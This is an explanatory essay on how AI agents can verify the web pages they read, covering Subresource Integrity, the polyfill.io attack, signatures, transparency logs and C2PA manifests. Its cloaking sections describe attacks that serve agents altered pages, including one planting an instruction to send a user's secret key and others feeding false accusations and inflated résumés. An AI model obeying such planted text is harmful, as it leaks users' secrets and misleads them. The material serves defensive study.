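Every major browser already supports a simpler integrity check than signed exchanges, which needed special certificates. With Subresource Integrity (SRI), a page that loads a script or stylesheet includes the file's expected hash, and the browser refuses the file if its hash doesn't match. WebDX's *Subresource integrity*, a compatibility record, dates Chrome's support to October 2015 and lists the feature as widely available since October 2020.

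Suppose the recall notice loads a menu script from another company's server. The manufacturer's web designer downloads the script, checks that it does nothing harmful, computes its digest and writes the digest in the "integrity" attribute of the page element that loads the script. MDN's *Subresource Integrity* explains that the digest may use SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512, and that a page may list several digests for one file. Before running the script, the browser computes the digest of the copy it received and compares it with the page's. If a single character has changed, the browser treats the download as failed and doesn't run the script.

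W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2025) says integrity hashes are meant to keep a break-in at a script's supplier from automatically compromising every site that loads the script. A site's designer has to trust only the version of the script they checked.

### What happened at polyfill.io

A polyfill is code that adds a missing feature to an old browser. The Financial Times originally developed polyfill.io, according to Willison's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024). The service identified each visitor's browser and sent only the polyfills that browser needed. A website could use it by adding one line to its pages.

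In February 2024 a Chinese company bought the domain and the project's GitHub account. Four months later, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was sending malware to visitors of the more than 100,000 sites that used it. The code Sansec decoded redirected people to a sports betting site. It ran only on certain mobile devices at certain hours and did nothing if it detected a site administrator, so an owner who opened their site on a desktop computer would have seen nothing wrong.

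A digest would have stopped the malware if the script had been a fixed file. Every visitor's browser would have compared the new file with the old digest and refused to run it, however well the malware hid itself once running. Content Security Policy, which lets a site list the origins its scripts may come from, would have protected visitors less. A site that used polyfill.io had to include it in the list, so the altered script would still have run. The redirect that Sansec decoded also needed a second script from a fake Google Analytics domain, which a list without that domain would have blocked, but a redirect written entirely into the first script would have worked.

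But the script varied by browser, a problem Eden (2018) had described six years earlier in *Dynamic JavaScript and SRI*. Firefox received a script that did almost nothing and Opera a much longer one, so no single digest could match both. A reader replied that a page could list the digests of all the versions, but admitted that finding them all might be hard. Eden recommended that sites keep their own copy of such code, as The Guardian did.

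After Sansec's report, Cloudflare, a CDN, began rewriting references to polyfill.io in other people's pages so that they led to its own safe copy. It did this to protect the pages' visitors, but if the pages had carried digests of their own content, the changed versions would have failed the check.

### Few scripts stay the same

Polyfill.io was not unusual. For *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, Ferdman and Nikiforakis (2023) collected almost six million scripts from 44,503 websites over 77 days. Of the scripts they saw every day, 27 percent never changed and 16 percent changed daily. They estimated that at least 31 percent of the websites, and perhaps as many as 98 percent, would be difficult to protect with exact digests alone.

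Suppliers change some scripts to fix bugs, and insert the time or a random name into others. Many sites also want to get updates automatically. *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) points out that a developer who links to the "latest" version of a library can't also state its digest. Adobe's *Subresource integrity (SRI) support* warns customers that if Adobe hosts their script, every update causes a period when the script doesn't match the digest.

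Use of SRI has grown. Cherubini, Humbert, Huguenin and colleagues put adoption at about 3.4 percent in the feature's first years. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac found SRI on 25.9 percent of desktop pages and 23.6 percent of mobile pages, about 2.5 points more than a year before. These figures overstate the protection, since a page counts even if it gives a digest for only one script out of fifty. When So and colleagues examined 8,911 websites that used SRI, the average site fully covered one outside supplier and left 15 with no digests, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of those 15.

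A newer header, Integrity-Policy, lets a site make the browser block any script or stylesheet that the page loads without a digest, according to MDN's *Integrity-Policy header*. In *Integrity Policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI*, Helme advises starting with the report-only version, which lets the files load but reports which ones lack a digest to the owner. An enforced policy would have blocked the polyfill.io script from the first day, and the owner would have had to drop it or host a copy.

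Chromium's *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2025) planned the header for Chrome 138, and Mozilla announced partial support for Firefox 145. According to CentralCSP's *Integrity Policy explained*, the current versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari all enforce it for scripts. Support for stylesheets is further behind. Chromium's *Integrity Policy Report Only*, a copy of compatibility data from January 2026, listed no stylesheet support for the report-only header in Chrome and only an experimental setting in Firefox.

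### The page has no digest of its own

SRI works because the digest and the script reach the browser from different places. An intruder at the supplier can change the script but not the digest, which is in the manufacturer's page. A study by So and colleagues found two websites that had lost this protection by fetching the digest from the supplier as well, so a compromised supplier could have changed both.

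An intermediary that can alter the recall notice can also rewrite the digests in the page, or delete them along with the Integrity-Policy header. No digest covers the notice itself. The buyer's agent starts from a web address, which doesn't specify what the page should contain. A product safety regulator that links to the notice can't attach a digest to the link, because SRI doesn't apply to ordinary links.

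The lot numbers are part of the page's text, so SRI never checks them, even if a script with the right digest put them there. A photograph of the label on a faulty heater is a separate file, but SRI doesn't cover images either. Google's notice *Intent to Ship: Signature-based Integrity* (2025) gives a technical reason. With the hash functions that SRI supports, the browser needs the whole file before it can check any of it. That is acceptable for a script, which can't run until it is complete, but images and videos appear while loading. Alex Russell, one of the reviewers who approved the proposal, asked whether SRI could cover images next.

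### Digests for a whole response

*Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024) defines two HTTP headers that can send a digest with any response, including a web page. Content-Digest covers the bytes in one message. Repr-Digest covers the complete file in the form the server selected, even if the message carries only part of it, so a program that downloads a long page in pieces can check the assembled result. A client can ask for a digest, but the server may decline, and a client that receives one may ignore it.

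The headers work well for detecting accidental changes. Suppose a faulty edge script garbles the lot number on a page, and the CDN forwards the manufacturer's original Repr-Digest. A harness that hashes the page it received and compares the result with that digest will find the error. But an attacker can remove the digest or replace it with a new one. Polli and Pardue recommend adding TLS or a signature, but the agent's TLS connection ends at the CDN, so TLS doesn't protect against changes made there.

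Compression alone can change the digest. In one of the standard's examples, a file contains the text {"hello": "world"}, and its SHA-256 digest begins with RK/0qy18. When the server compresses the file with Brotli, the Repr-Digest begins with d435Qo+n, because it covers the compressed form. The client can recover the same text from both. Servers can also compress at different levels, so two servers may send different digests for the same unaltered page.

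### One changed digit and one conversion

Converting the recall notice to Markdown causes a bigger problem, which a toy digest can show. Computers store every character as a number, such as 49 for "1" and 55 for "7". The digest starts with a total of zero. For each character in the text, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's number and keeps only the last four digits.

In the line `<p>Lot 4471</p>`, the marks in angle brackets tell the browser that this is a paragraph. The first character, "<", has the code 60, so the total starts at 60. The second, "p", is 112, so the total becomes 60 × 31 + 112 = 1,972. The third, ">", is 62, which gives 1,972 × 31 + 62 = 61,194, and keeping only the last four digits leaves 1194. After all 15 characters the total is 3828, which the manufacturer publishes as the digest.

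| What the agent receives | Toy digest | Matches 3828? | Advice to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<p>Lot 4471</p>`, as published | 3828 | Yes | Right |
| `<p>Lot 4477</p>`, with one digit changed | 4954 | No | Wrong |
| `<p>Lot 4471</p>`, with a line break added at the end | 8678 | No | Right |
| `Lot 4471`, converted to Markdown | 6073 | No | Right |

A forger could beat this toy hash in seconds because it has only 10,000 possible values. SHA-256 would stop the forger, but the same rows of the four would match. With either hash, the harness can detect that the file has changed but not how. If it rejects every mismatch, it rejects the notice on any site where a CDN converts pages or trims spaces, and if it allows mismatches, it also accepts 4477.

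As with signed exchanges, an agent can check the HTML first and convert it afterwards. This works if nobody earlier on the path has converted the page, but it loses the saving that makes CDN conversion attractive. The manufacturer could instead write its own Markdown version and publish a second digest for it. If the CDN made the Markdown and computed the digest, a file missing the table of lots could still pass the check.

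Another answer is a more tolerant check, such as the "structural signatures" that So and colleagues describe for scripts. These hash the structure of a program and ignore differences such as renamed variables. In their sample of frequently changing scripts, 91 percent changed their structural signature on an average day. When the signatures also ignored data, such as numbers and text inside the code, the figure fell to 32 percent. That is a big gain for scripts, but the lot number in the recall notice is data, so this kind of check would accept the notice with 4477 in it. The researchers conclude that a client can't separate harmless changes from malicious ones without outside knowledge of what should change.

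The same researchers later built LiMS, a system that lets site owners supply this knowledge (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025, *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*). The owner writes policies about the properties a file should have. A policy might require an exact digest, or only that a script keeps coming from the same region and loads no scripts from new companies. The researchers tested LiMS on a sample of 450 websites, and it added some hundreds of milliseconds to the first visit.

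The manufacturer could in principle write a policy requiring every lot on its internal list to appear in the notice. But LiMS applies its policies on a server and reuses each decision for many visitors, so a supplier that targets certain visitors, as polyfill.io did, might send the server a clean file. LiMS's browser code also comes from the website, so a CDN that alters pages could remove it.

### A key instead of a fixed digest

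Signatures solve the half of the problem that involves forgery. Under HTTP Message Signatures, the standard that Backman edited, the sender chooses which parts of a message to sign. One header lists those parts and identifies the key, and another holds the signature. The sender signs a header containing the page's digest rather than the page itself. The client verifies the signature, then checks the page against the digest.

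If the manufacturer signed the recall notice this way before it reached the CDN, the CDN could not change 4471 and produce a matching signature. But the sender has to choose carefully which parts to sign. Polli and Pardue warn that if the signature leaves out the headers that describe the page's format, somebody can change them and make a genuine page fail verification. If the signature leaves out the address, another page the manufacturer signed could replace the notice. Signed exchanges always covered the address.

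The standard also leaves each application to decide how clients learn the sender's key. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a draft from a group that develops proposals for the web, settles this for scripts and stylesheets. The page states the supplier's public key where it would otherwise state a digest. When the script arrives, the browser goes through three checks:

1. It verifies the signature over the digest header, using the public key that came with the response.
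2. It confirms that this is the key stated in the page.
3. It computes the digest of the script and compares it with the signed one.

The supplier can now update the script every day, or send a different one to each browser, without asking any website to change its pages. The browser checks the digest after decompressing the file, so compression doesn't affect the result.

Whether signing would have protected the polyfill.io sites depends on who held the key after the sale. If the seller had kept it, browsers would have blocked the new owner's code. But a service that builds a script for each request probably needs the key on its servers, and a buyer who takes over the service would probably get it too. The malware would then have carried a valid signature. WICG acknowledges that a signature proves who signed a file, but not that the file is what the website's developer expected.

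It also acknowledges two weaknesses that signed exchanges had. An attacker can deliver an old version with its old signature, and the signature's expiry date is optional, whereas a signed exchange was valid for at most seven days. If somebody steals the key, every website that lists it in its pages must edit them. A page can list more than one key, which makes a planned change of key easier.

In August 2025, Google announced the feature for Chrome 141, and Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 141* lists it among that version's changes. At the time of the announcement, Mozilla had not taken a position, and the developers of WebKit, Safari's engine, supported the proposal.

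| Tool | What it protects | Who vouches for the content | Where the client gets the digest or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subresource Integrity | An exact script or stylesheet | The page that loads it | That page |
| Digest fields | Any response, against accidents | Whoever last set the header | The same response |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts the sender signs, and the body if they include a digest | The holder of the private key | Each application decides |
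| Signature-based integrity | A script or stylesheet that may change | The supplier, with its private key | The page that loads it |

None of these gives the buyer's agent a trustworthy key for the recall notice. A signed response can include a public key, but an intermediary could alter the notice, sign it with its own key and include that key instead. The second of the browser's three checks prevents this for scripts, because the page specifies the right key, but nothing specifies the right key for the page itself. The agent's developer could keep a list of publishers' keys, or the harness could save the key from an earlier visit. A saved key doesn't help on the first visit, and if the key later changes, the harness can't easily tell whether the publisher has replaced it or someone has taken over the site.

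### What agents check

It is unclear whether any agent's fetch tool checks digest fields or signatures on responses. If Anthropic's web fetch tool ran such a check, the result would apparently not reach the model, since the tool's documented output has no field for it. SRI also doesn't help a tool that never runs scripts, because the tool throws away the files that SRI protects.

An agent that works in an ordinary browser does get SRI's protection, but it may not notice when a blocked script leaves content out of the page. Suppose a script builds the table of lots in a recall notice, and the supplier updates the script before the manufacturer updates the digest. The browser refuses to run the script and records an error for developers, so the agent receives the notice without the table. A person might see that the page looks broken, but the model may report that the notice doesn't mention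 lot 4471. A well-designed harness would pass the browser's error to the model along with the text.

An agent that has read the page may also pass its contents to another agent. A buyer might use one agent to research heaters and another to place the order. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) studied such handoffs and notes that messages in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, have no integrity fields. It proposes a manifest, a signed list of the user's requirements that every receiving agent's software verifies. Before signing, the software writes the list in one standard form, so differences in spacing don't affect verification. In the paper's tests, a design that left the deciding check to a language model cost as much as the signed manifest and, under attack, broke the requirements 20 percentage points more often.

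As the paper acknowledges, the manifest has the same limitation as a digest of the recall notice, because agents can't summarise the content and still verify it. If the research agent shortens the list to save tokens, the signature no longer matches. The ordering agent then needs the full signed original alongside the summary, or it has to trust the research agent's account of the list.

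## What if a site serves agents a different page on purpose?

Signatures and digests can detect changes to a page after the publisher has signed it, but they don't help if the publisher itself sends agents a different page. Suppose the heater manufacturer wants fewer refund claims, so it shows the full recall notice to people with browsers, including journalists and safety regulators, and sends AI agents a version without lot 4471. Serving different versions of a page to different visitors in this way is called cloaking.

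The manufacturer can sign both versions with the same key. The agent's copy then has the right address, a valid certificate and a matching digest, because a signed exchange ties a page to an address but doesn't limit the address to one page. Someone with both copies could use the signatures as evidence that the manufacturer issued both, but someone would first have to notice the difference.

Dishonest sites used cloaking against search engines for decades, showing the search engine a better page than visitors got. A person who clicked on the result saw the real page and could complain. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) point out in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* that an agent's user can't do this, because the user reads only the agent's answer and never sees the page.

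### Two demonstrations

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a "parallel-poisoned web" that only agents can see. Zychlinski built a small internal website with documentation for programmers, which displayed normally for people who opened it in a browser. When the server detected an agent, it sent a different page that told the agent to authenticate itself with a secret key from the user's computer. The server is designed to then send the real documentation, so the user sees a finished task and no sign of the theft.

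Zychlinski tested the attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it succeeded with all three. Zychlinski doesn't report how many attempts this took. The test covered one product on one site with models from 2025, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would work today.

That attack used a planted instruction, but one that the security company SPLX tested two months later changed only the facts. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for an invented designer. The site sent ordinary browsers a friendly portfolio and AI tools a profile that called the designer a "Notorious Product Saboteur". OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency.

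In a second test, SPLX asked Atlas to rank five invented job candidates from their online résumés. One candidate's site sent AI tools a version with inflated titles and extra leadership claims. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked them first. When SPLX gave the same model local copies of the résumés that human visitors saw, the candidate scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates got the same scores both times, so the inflated résumé probably caused the difference, rather than the switch to local files.

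### How well sites can recognise agents

A site can often recognise an agent easily because each request normally carries a User-Agent header that names the software. AI companies publish the names their agents use, such as ChatGPT-User, and many also publish their agents' network addresses.

A site can identify an agent even if the agent hides its name. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up nine test servers and sent 12 automated tools to them, including six web agents based on language models. They recorded the connection, headers and browser characteristics. From these traces they could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another, without tracking their behavior over several visits.

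Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their browser characteristics to blend in with human visitors, but Fayolle and colleagues found that features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect. However, their examples of human traffic came from their own machines, and a popular site with more varied visitors might mistake some people for agents. These mistakes could expose a dishonest site, because a person who receives the agents' page may notice something is wrong.

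### What live sites do

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether real websites treat agents differently. They started from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains and got usable results from 4,705 distinct sites. Their system, PARALLAX, requested up to three pages from each site as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under 15 other identities. For nearly all of those identities, it changed only the name in the User-Agent header.

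| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again, as a control | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Refusal was therefore far more common than alteration. Most of the sites that refused seem to have done so because the request came from an imitation of a real fetcher. When the researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused, it received 77 percent of them. A refusal can still mislead the user, as a bot challenge can. In tests with six models, answers based on refusal pages nearly always differed materially from answers based on the real page.

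Most of the altered content had little to do with AI. Sites often sent a shorter or simpler page to any visitor that didn't look like a browser, including the unknown bot. The share of sites that altered content was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher for the AI names than for that bot. Chen and colleagues reviewed the suspicious text by hand and found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent every AI identity a page with a bank's sponsored text.

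Schmalbach's *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (2026) describes two versions of Time magazine's site, with advertisements in the AI agents' version that no person would see. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) reports that Time began serving advertisements to about 70 agents on 28 July 2026.

Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found an advertisement on about a quarter of the tested pages served to agents. The ad came before the article and made up 41 to 70 percent of the file. Its text included questions that a customer might ask an assistant, such as which online banks charge no cash machine fees, with answers that named the advertiser first. Googlebot received the same page as people.

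Perplexity, which licenses Time's content, called the ads deceptive. In Time's defence, Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* notes that each ad starts with a "sponsored content" label that no policy yet requires. Lane doubts the label is enough. Many AI systems split a page into chunks and retrieve only some of them, so a model may read the bank's claims under Time's address without the label.

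The study found only four such sites out of 4,705, but it could have missed the most careful ones. The researchers sent their imitation agent requests from ordinary network addresses, so a site that checks addresses could have shown its altered page only to the real ChatGPT. They did use Anthropic's real fetcher, but for only 326 pages. The study also tested popular sites, which have reputations to lose, so the practice may be more common among sites with less to lose, such as a new shop selling recalled heaters.

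### Honest differences

Many sites have good reasons to send agents something different, such as a Markdown version or a page in another language. Paywalls can also affect what an agent reads. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* explains that MIT Technology Review sends the full article and hides it behind a pop-up, so an AI browser can read text that a visitor without a subscription can't see. The Wall Street Journal withholds the full text until the reader logs in, so an agent without an account can't read the whole article.

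Some sites deliberately withhold information from bots. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) gives the example of prices that a business considers commercially sensitive. Some people defend a site's right to choose what it tells each audience, while others worry about the lack of transparency, especially when the site is powerful.

An honest version may leave things out, but it shouldn't contradict the public page or omit a fact that would change the user's decision. The buyer loses nothing if the Markdown notice has no menu, and a paywalled extract does little harm if the agent can tell it is incomplete. A notice that looks complete but leaves out lot 4471 is deceptive, even if every number on it is correct.

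Another clue is whether the agent requested the version or the site chose it based on the agent's identity. If the agent asked for Markdown or German, anyone else can request the same version and compare, but the user may have no way to see a version chosen for the agent. Time's pages are a mixed case because they label the advertisements but show them only to agents.

A site's stated policies are a poor guide to how it treats agents. Lane found that Time's llms.txt, a file that sites write for language models, permitted four named companies and barred everyone else. Yet Anthropic's agents received the pages with advertisements. In the PARALLAX study, 88 percent of the refusals that AI fetchers met came from sites that didn't exclude them in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should avoid.

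Openly published text can also do harm. About 70 sites in that study used llms.txt to tell models how to describe them, which pages to prefer or what to recommend. Models' answers matched these requests 56.9 percent of the time when the request was present and 50.0 percent when the researchers had removed it. Warning the models that retrieved text was untrusted left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points. But anyone can read an llms.txt file and object to it, which isn't true of a page that only agents receive.

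### Web Bot Auth proves the agent to the site

Anyone can copy the name ChatGPT-User, so sites refuse honest agents along with impostors. Web Bot Auth would let an agent prove its identity by signing its requests. An IETF working group has taken it up, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the current draft.

Suppose the buyer's agent requests the recall notice. The AI company has a private signing key and publishes the matching public key on its website. The agent's software uses the private key to sign the name of the manufacturer's site, the address of the public key, and the times the signature starts and expires. The manufacturer's server, or its CDN, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody who holds the AI company's key signed the request.

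The site doesn't sign anything in return, so the agent learns nothing new about the page. The agent's signature also doesn't show that the agent is well behaved or that a particular user sent it. The draft leaves those judgments to the site.

Web Bot Auth would help honest agents get past the refusals, particularly agents from small developers who can't afford their own network addresses. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call verifiable identity the foundation of a trustworthy web for agents. Web Bot Auth would also make cloaking more reliable. An August version of the draft by Meunier and Major lists "Providing different content to bots" among the uses it would support.

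Auditing would become harder too. Lane and the PARALLAX team saw the agents' version of Time's pages by copying the agents' names. If a site sends its special page only to requests with a valid signature, an outside auditor can't obtain it this way, and the AI company or someone working with it would have to run the test.

An agent can still make some requests without a signature. The August draft says that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evasive. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early draft, explores authentication that doesn't name the bot. Hiding which company runs a bot would make it harder for a site to single out that company's agents, but a site that identifies a visitor as a bot can still send all bots a separate page.

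### Committing to one version in public

A transparency log is a public record where new entries can be added, but existing ones can't be changed or removed without detection. If the manufacturer had to log every version of its notice before a browser would accept it, the regulator could look up what agents receive.

Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) is a proposed web standard that works in this way. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains the design. If the manufacturer joined, the process would look like this:

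1. The manufacturer writes a manifest, a file that lists the digest of each file on its site and the path where the file belongs. The manifest also states which types of file browsers must check.
2. It sends the manifest's digest to a transparency service, which adds it to the log for that site. A separate host keeps the files themselves, so that anyone can look up what a digest stands for.
3. Independent organisations called witnesses check that the service has only added entries to the site's log, and then sign the new state.
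4. When a browser visits, the site sends the manifest, a proof that it is the newest entry in the log, and the witnesses' signatures.
5. The browser checks the proof and the signatures, computes the digests of the files it receives, and rejects code that isn't covered.

The log uses a chain of digests so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. Suppose the manufacturer logs manifests on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The first link is the digest of Monday's manifest. The second is the digest of the first link together with Tuesday's manifest, and the third is made the same way from the second link and Wednesday's manifest. If somebody later replaces Monday's manifest, all three links change, and the last one no longer matches the value that the witnesses signed.

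Checking every site's chain separately would be a lot of work, so the service arranges all the chains in a tree with a single digest at the top, and the witnesses sign that digest. Rosenberg estimates that the entries for 100 million sites would take about 26 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop could store.

An attacker who took over the site might stop sending proofs. To prevent this, browsers would come with a list of participating sites and demand proof from each. A site could leave the scheme, but its departure would stay visible in the log for some time. Rosenberg also suggests making browsers wait 24 hours before they accept a departure, so that an attacker couldn't withdraw the site and immediately serve malicious code.

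Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* announced a prototype of this design in May 2026. It is available in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test edition, but users have to turn it on in the settings. Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are working on the design with Mozilla.

### What a log would do about cloaking

Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues summed up the log's purpose as "Detection, not prevention!" in their 2026 conference talk on *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*. The browser blocks code that isn't in the log, but it still runs harmful code that has been logged. The log preserves the evidence for anyone who investigates.

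A manufacturer could likewise still cloak a recall notice, but not in secret. In the manifest format that Rosenberg describes, each entry starts with a digest and then gives a path, so the manufacturer could apparently list two digests for the same path, and the browser would accept either version. But the regulator could see from the manifest that the address had two versions, download both and find that only one included lot 4471.

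The manufacturer could also send agents an old version of the page whose proof is still valid. Under Rosenberg's proposal, the witnesses' signatures might stay valid for a week, so after adding lot 4471, the manufacturer could keep sending agents the previous version until its signatures expired. Signed exchanges had the same weakness. Rosenberg accepts this risk because browsers would otherwise have to contact another server on each visit, and argues that auditors could cope with about eight valid versions of a site but not with 100,000.

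A larger limitation is that sites choose whether to join. A manufacturer that plans to deceive agents has no reason to join, and as long as few sites have, staying out isn't suspicious. A regulator could require companies to log their recall notices, and an agent could then reject any that weren't in the log.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* describes a related system that adds the developers' signatures. It is a Firefox extension, still at the alpha stage, that compares a site's code with a manifest its developers have signed and logged, and blocks the page if the code doesn't match. The Foundation built it for SecureDrop, its system for whistleblowers, where an intruder on the server could otherwise send altered code to one chosen source. WEBCAT would protect against a dishonest server only if the server's operator didn't also control the developers' keys. If the manufacturer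 controlled both, it could sign two different notices.

### Why these systems protect code

WAICT's designers were mainly concerned with applications such as encrypted messengers. A messenger's server should not be able to read the messages, but it also supplies the code that encrypts them, so a malicious server could send one user a version that leaks all their messages. This code suits a log because every user can run the same version, developers release updates at intervals, and experts can inspect each update.

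A static recall notice could fit the same system. Rosenberg's example manifest includes a site's index.html page along with its scripts. The notice is public, and the manufacturer could publish the same list for every country. But during the first days of the recall, each lot added to the list would require a new manifest. The transparency service collects updates from many sites before requesting the witnesses' signatures, so an urgent correction might have to wait for the next round.

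News sites would find this harder, since editors revise stories throughout the day and every new headline changes the homepage. Customers' comments are harder still, because if the manufacturer includes them in the notice's HTML, every new comment changes the digest. The manufacturer could log the notice without the comments and load them separately, but the agent would then need to know which part of the finished page the log covers.

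Personalised pages conflict with the purpose of a log. A page that lists a customer's own heaters has a different digest for each customer, so the log would fill up with versions that nobody could audit. The company would also have to give its customers' private pages to the public file host for an auditor to read them. A site could instead log a common template and the code that fills it in, but a server could still send false data to that code.

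An AI company's fetcher that downloads HTML without a browser would have to implement all these checks itself.

### Fetching the page more than once

A harness can also detect cloaking without the site's cooperation by requesting the page under several identities and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues recommend that answer engines also fetch each page while identifying as a browser, and flag text that appears only in the agent's copy. This check would have exposed the advertisements on Time's pages.

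Pages also change for innocent reasons, such as new headlines or rotating advertisements. When the researchers compared two ordinary Chrome fetches and counted every difference in the text, they flagged 7.2 percent of sites. The same crude comparison flagged 7.7 to 8.9 percent for the AI identities, so most of the sites it flags would be false positives.

PARALLAX reduces false alarms by measuring how much a page changes on its own. It fetches the page as Chrome at the beginning and end of a series, with the other identities in between. It splits each text into overlapping runs of five words and calculates what share of the runs two copies have in common. The dissimilarity is one minus that share. The system takes the agent's dissimilarity from whichever Chrome copy it resembles more, and subtracts the dissimilarity between the two Chrome copies:

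displacement = min(d(Chrome 1, agent), d(Chrome 2, agent)) − d(Chrome 1, Chrome 2)

A second measure counts words in sentences that appear only in the agent's copy. The researchers used a third Chrome fetch, at a random point in the series, to measure how often the method raises a false alarm. They set the thresholds to give false alarms on about 1 percent of sites, and measured 0.9 percent. The system found 97 percent of the changes planted on test pages.

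The system could still miss the change that matters most to the buyer. Suppose the notice has 304 words, and so 300 runs of five words. Changing 4471 to 4477 in the middle alters five runs. The two copies then share 295 of 305 different runs, which gives a dissimilarity of 1 − 295/305, or about 0.03, below the system's threshold of 0.05. The second measure may not help, because it ignores a sentence if most of its three-word runs also appear in the browser's copy. The test pages did include altered digits, but a single digit in a long notice is a particularly hard case. The system did worst on small deletions, finding 42 percent of them.

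A narrower comparison would work better for the buyer. The harness could fetch the notice once as an agent and once as a browser, and check only whether 4471 appears in both copies, so new headlines wouldn't affect the result. A mismatch could still be innocent, caused by an update between fetches or separate lists for Germany and America, so the agent should report it to the buyer instead of accusing the manufacturer.

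The full method needs 18 requests per page, spaced two seconds apart, and takes about a minute. That is reasonable for an occasional audit but slow for a buyer waiting for an answer. Even one extra fetch doubles the load on sites whose operators already complain about bots. The check also requires an agent to pose as a browser, which undermines the honest identification that Web Bot Auth is meant to encourage.

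The program that makes the requests can also distort the result. Lane first tested Time's site with a program called curl and concluded that the site blocked GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. When Lane sent the same names from a Python program, all three received the Markdown pages. The site had apparently blocked curl because of how it opened its encrypted connection, so Lane advises repeating such tests with a second, unrelated program.

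Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the manufacturer's server can send the doctored notice both times if it recognises the second fetch as an agent in disguise. The buyer's own browser is a better source for the second copy than a residential proxy. If a lot of money or somebody's safety depends on the answer, the agent can give the buyer the link and ask them to look for lot 4471 themselves.

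## What can provenance manifests prove about what an agent read?

A provenance manifest is a signed record of where a piece of content came from and what people or software have done to it. Unlike a website's certificate, a manifest can be stored inside a photograph's file and stay with it when somebody copies the photograph from the site. The main standard for manifests comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found, which calls its manifests Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support the standard.

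C2PA designed manifests mainly for pictures, sound and video, and has only recently extended them to plain text and web pages. The buyer's agent could use a manifest to verify a photograph of a faulty heater's label, or the recall notice itself.

### The parts of a manifest

Suppose the engineer uses a camera that supports the standard to photograph a label showing lot 4471. The December 2025 version of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes what the camera adds to the picture file.

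| Part | In the photograph of the label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | The camera's details, a thumbnail, the action "created" | Make statements about the picture |
| Hard binding (also an assertion) | A digest of the file, leaving out the manifest | Ties the manifest to this exact file |
| Claim | A list of the assertions with a digest of each | Fixes which statements belong together |
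| Claim signature | A signature over the claim | Shows who vouches for it |

The claim separates statements the signer made from statements the signing software only collected. For example, a camera's model name can be in the first group, while a caption the engineer typed might be in the second.

The signer's certificate must come from an authority that the checking software trusts. C2PA keeps a list of such authorities for the cameras and programs that sign claims, and C2PA (2025) describes a second list for services that issue trusted time stamps. A time stamp shows that the signature existed at a certain moment, so the photograph can still pass the check years after the certificate expires.

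If the engineer crops the photograph, the editing program adds a second manifest that lists the original as its "parent" and the crop as an action. A designer who combines several photographs can record each as a component, and the manifest for an AI-generated picture can list the prompt as an input. The file thus builds up a chain of earlier versions.

Only the last manifest has a digest that matches the current file, because the earlier ones describe earlier versions of the picture. If the person who cropped the photograph also changed 4471 to 4477, and the program recorded only the crop, both signatures would still be valid. The specification recommends marking each list of actions as complete or incomplete, but the program that writes the list also does the marking.

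### Checking the photograph

When the agent's harness downloads the uncropped photograph, its checking software, called a validator, works roughly as follows:

1. It finds the last manifest in the file and verifies the claim signature with the public key in the signer's certificate.
2. It confirms that the certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, and that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.
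3. It computes the digest of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
4. It computes the digest of the file, skipping the manifest, and compares it with the hard binding.
5. It reports the signer, the recorded history and any errors.

If someone paints a 7 over the last digit of the lot number, the fourth step fails. If they also replace the digest in the hard binding, the third step fails. If they then correct the claim to match, the first step fails.

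A forger can avoid all three failures by deleting the manifest and signing a new one with their own certificate. If the certificate comes from a trusted authority, every step succeeds, but the report shows a different signer. The harness therefore has to know which signer to expect. C2PA's list isn't enough to determine this, because the certificate may name a camera or an editing program instead of a publisher.

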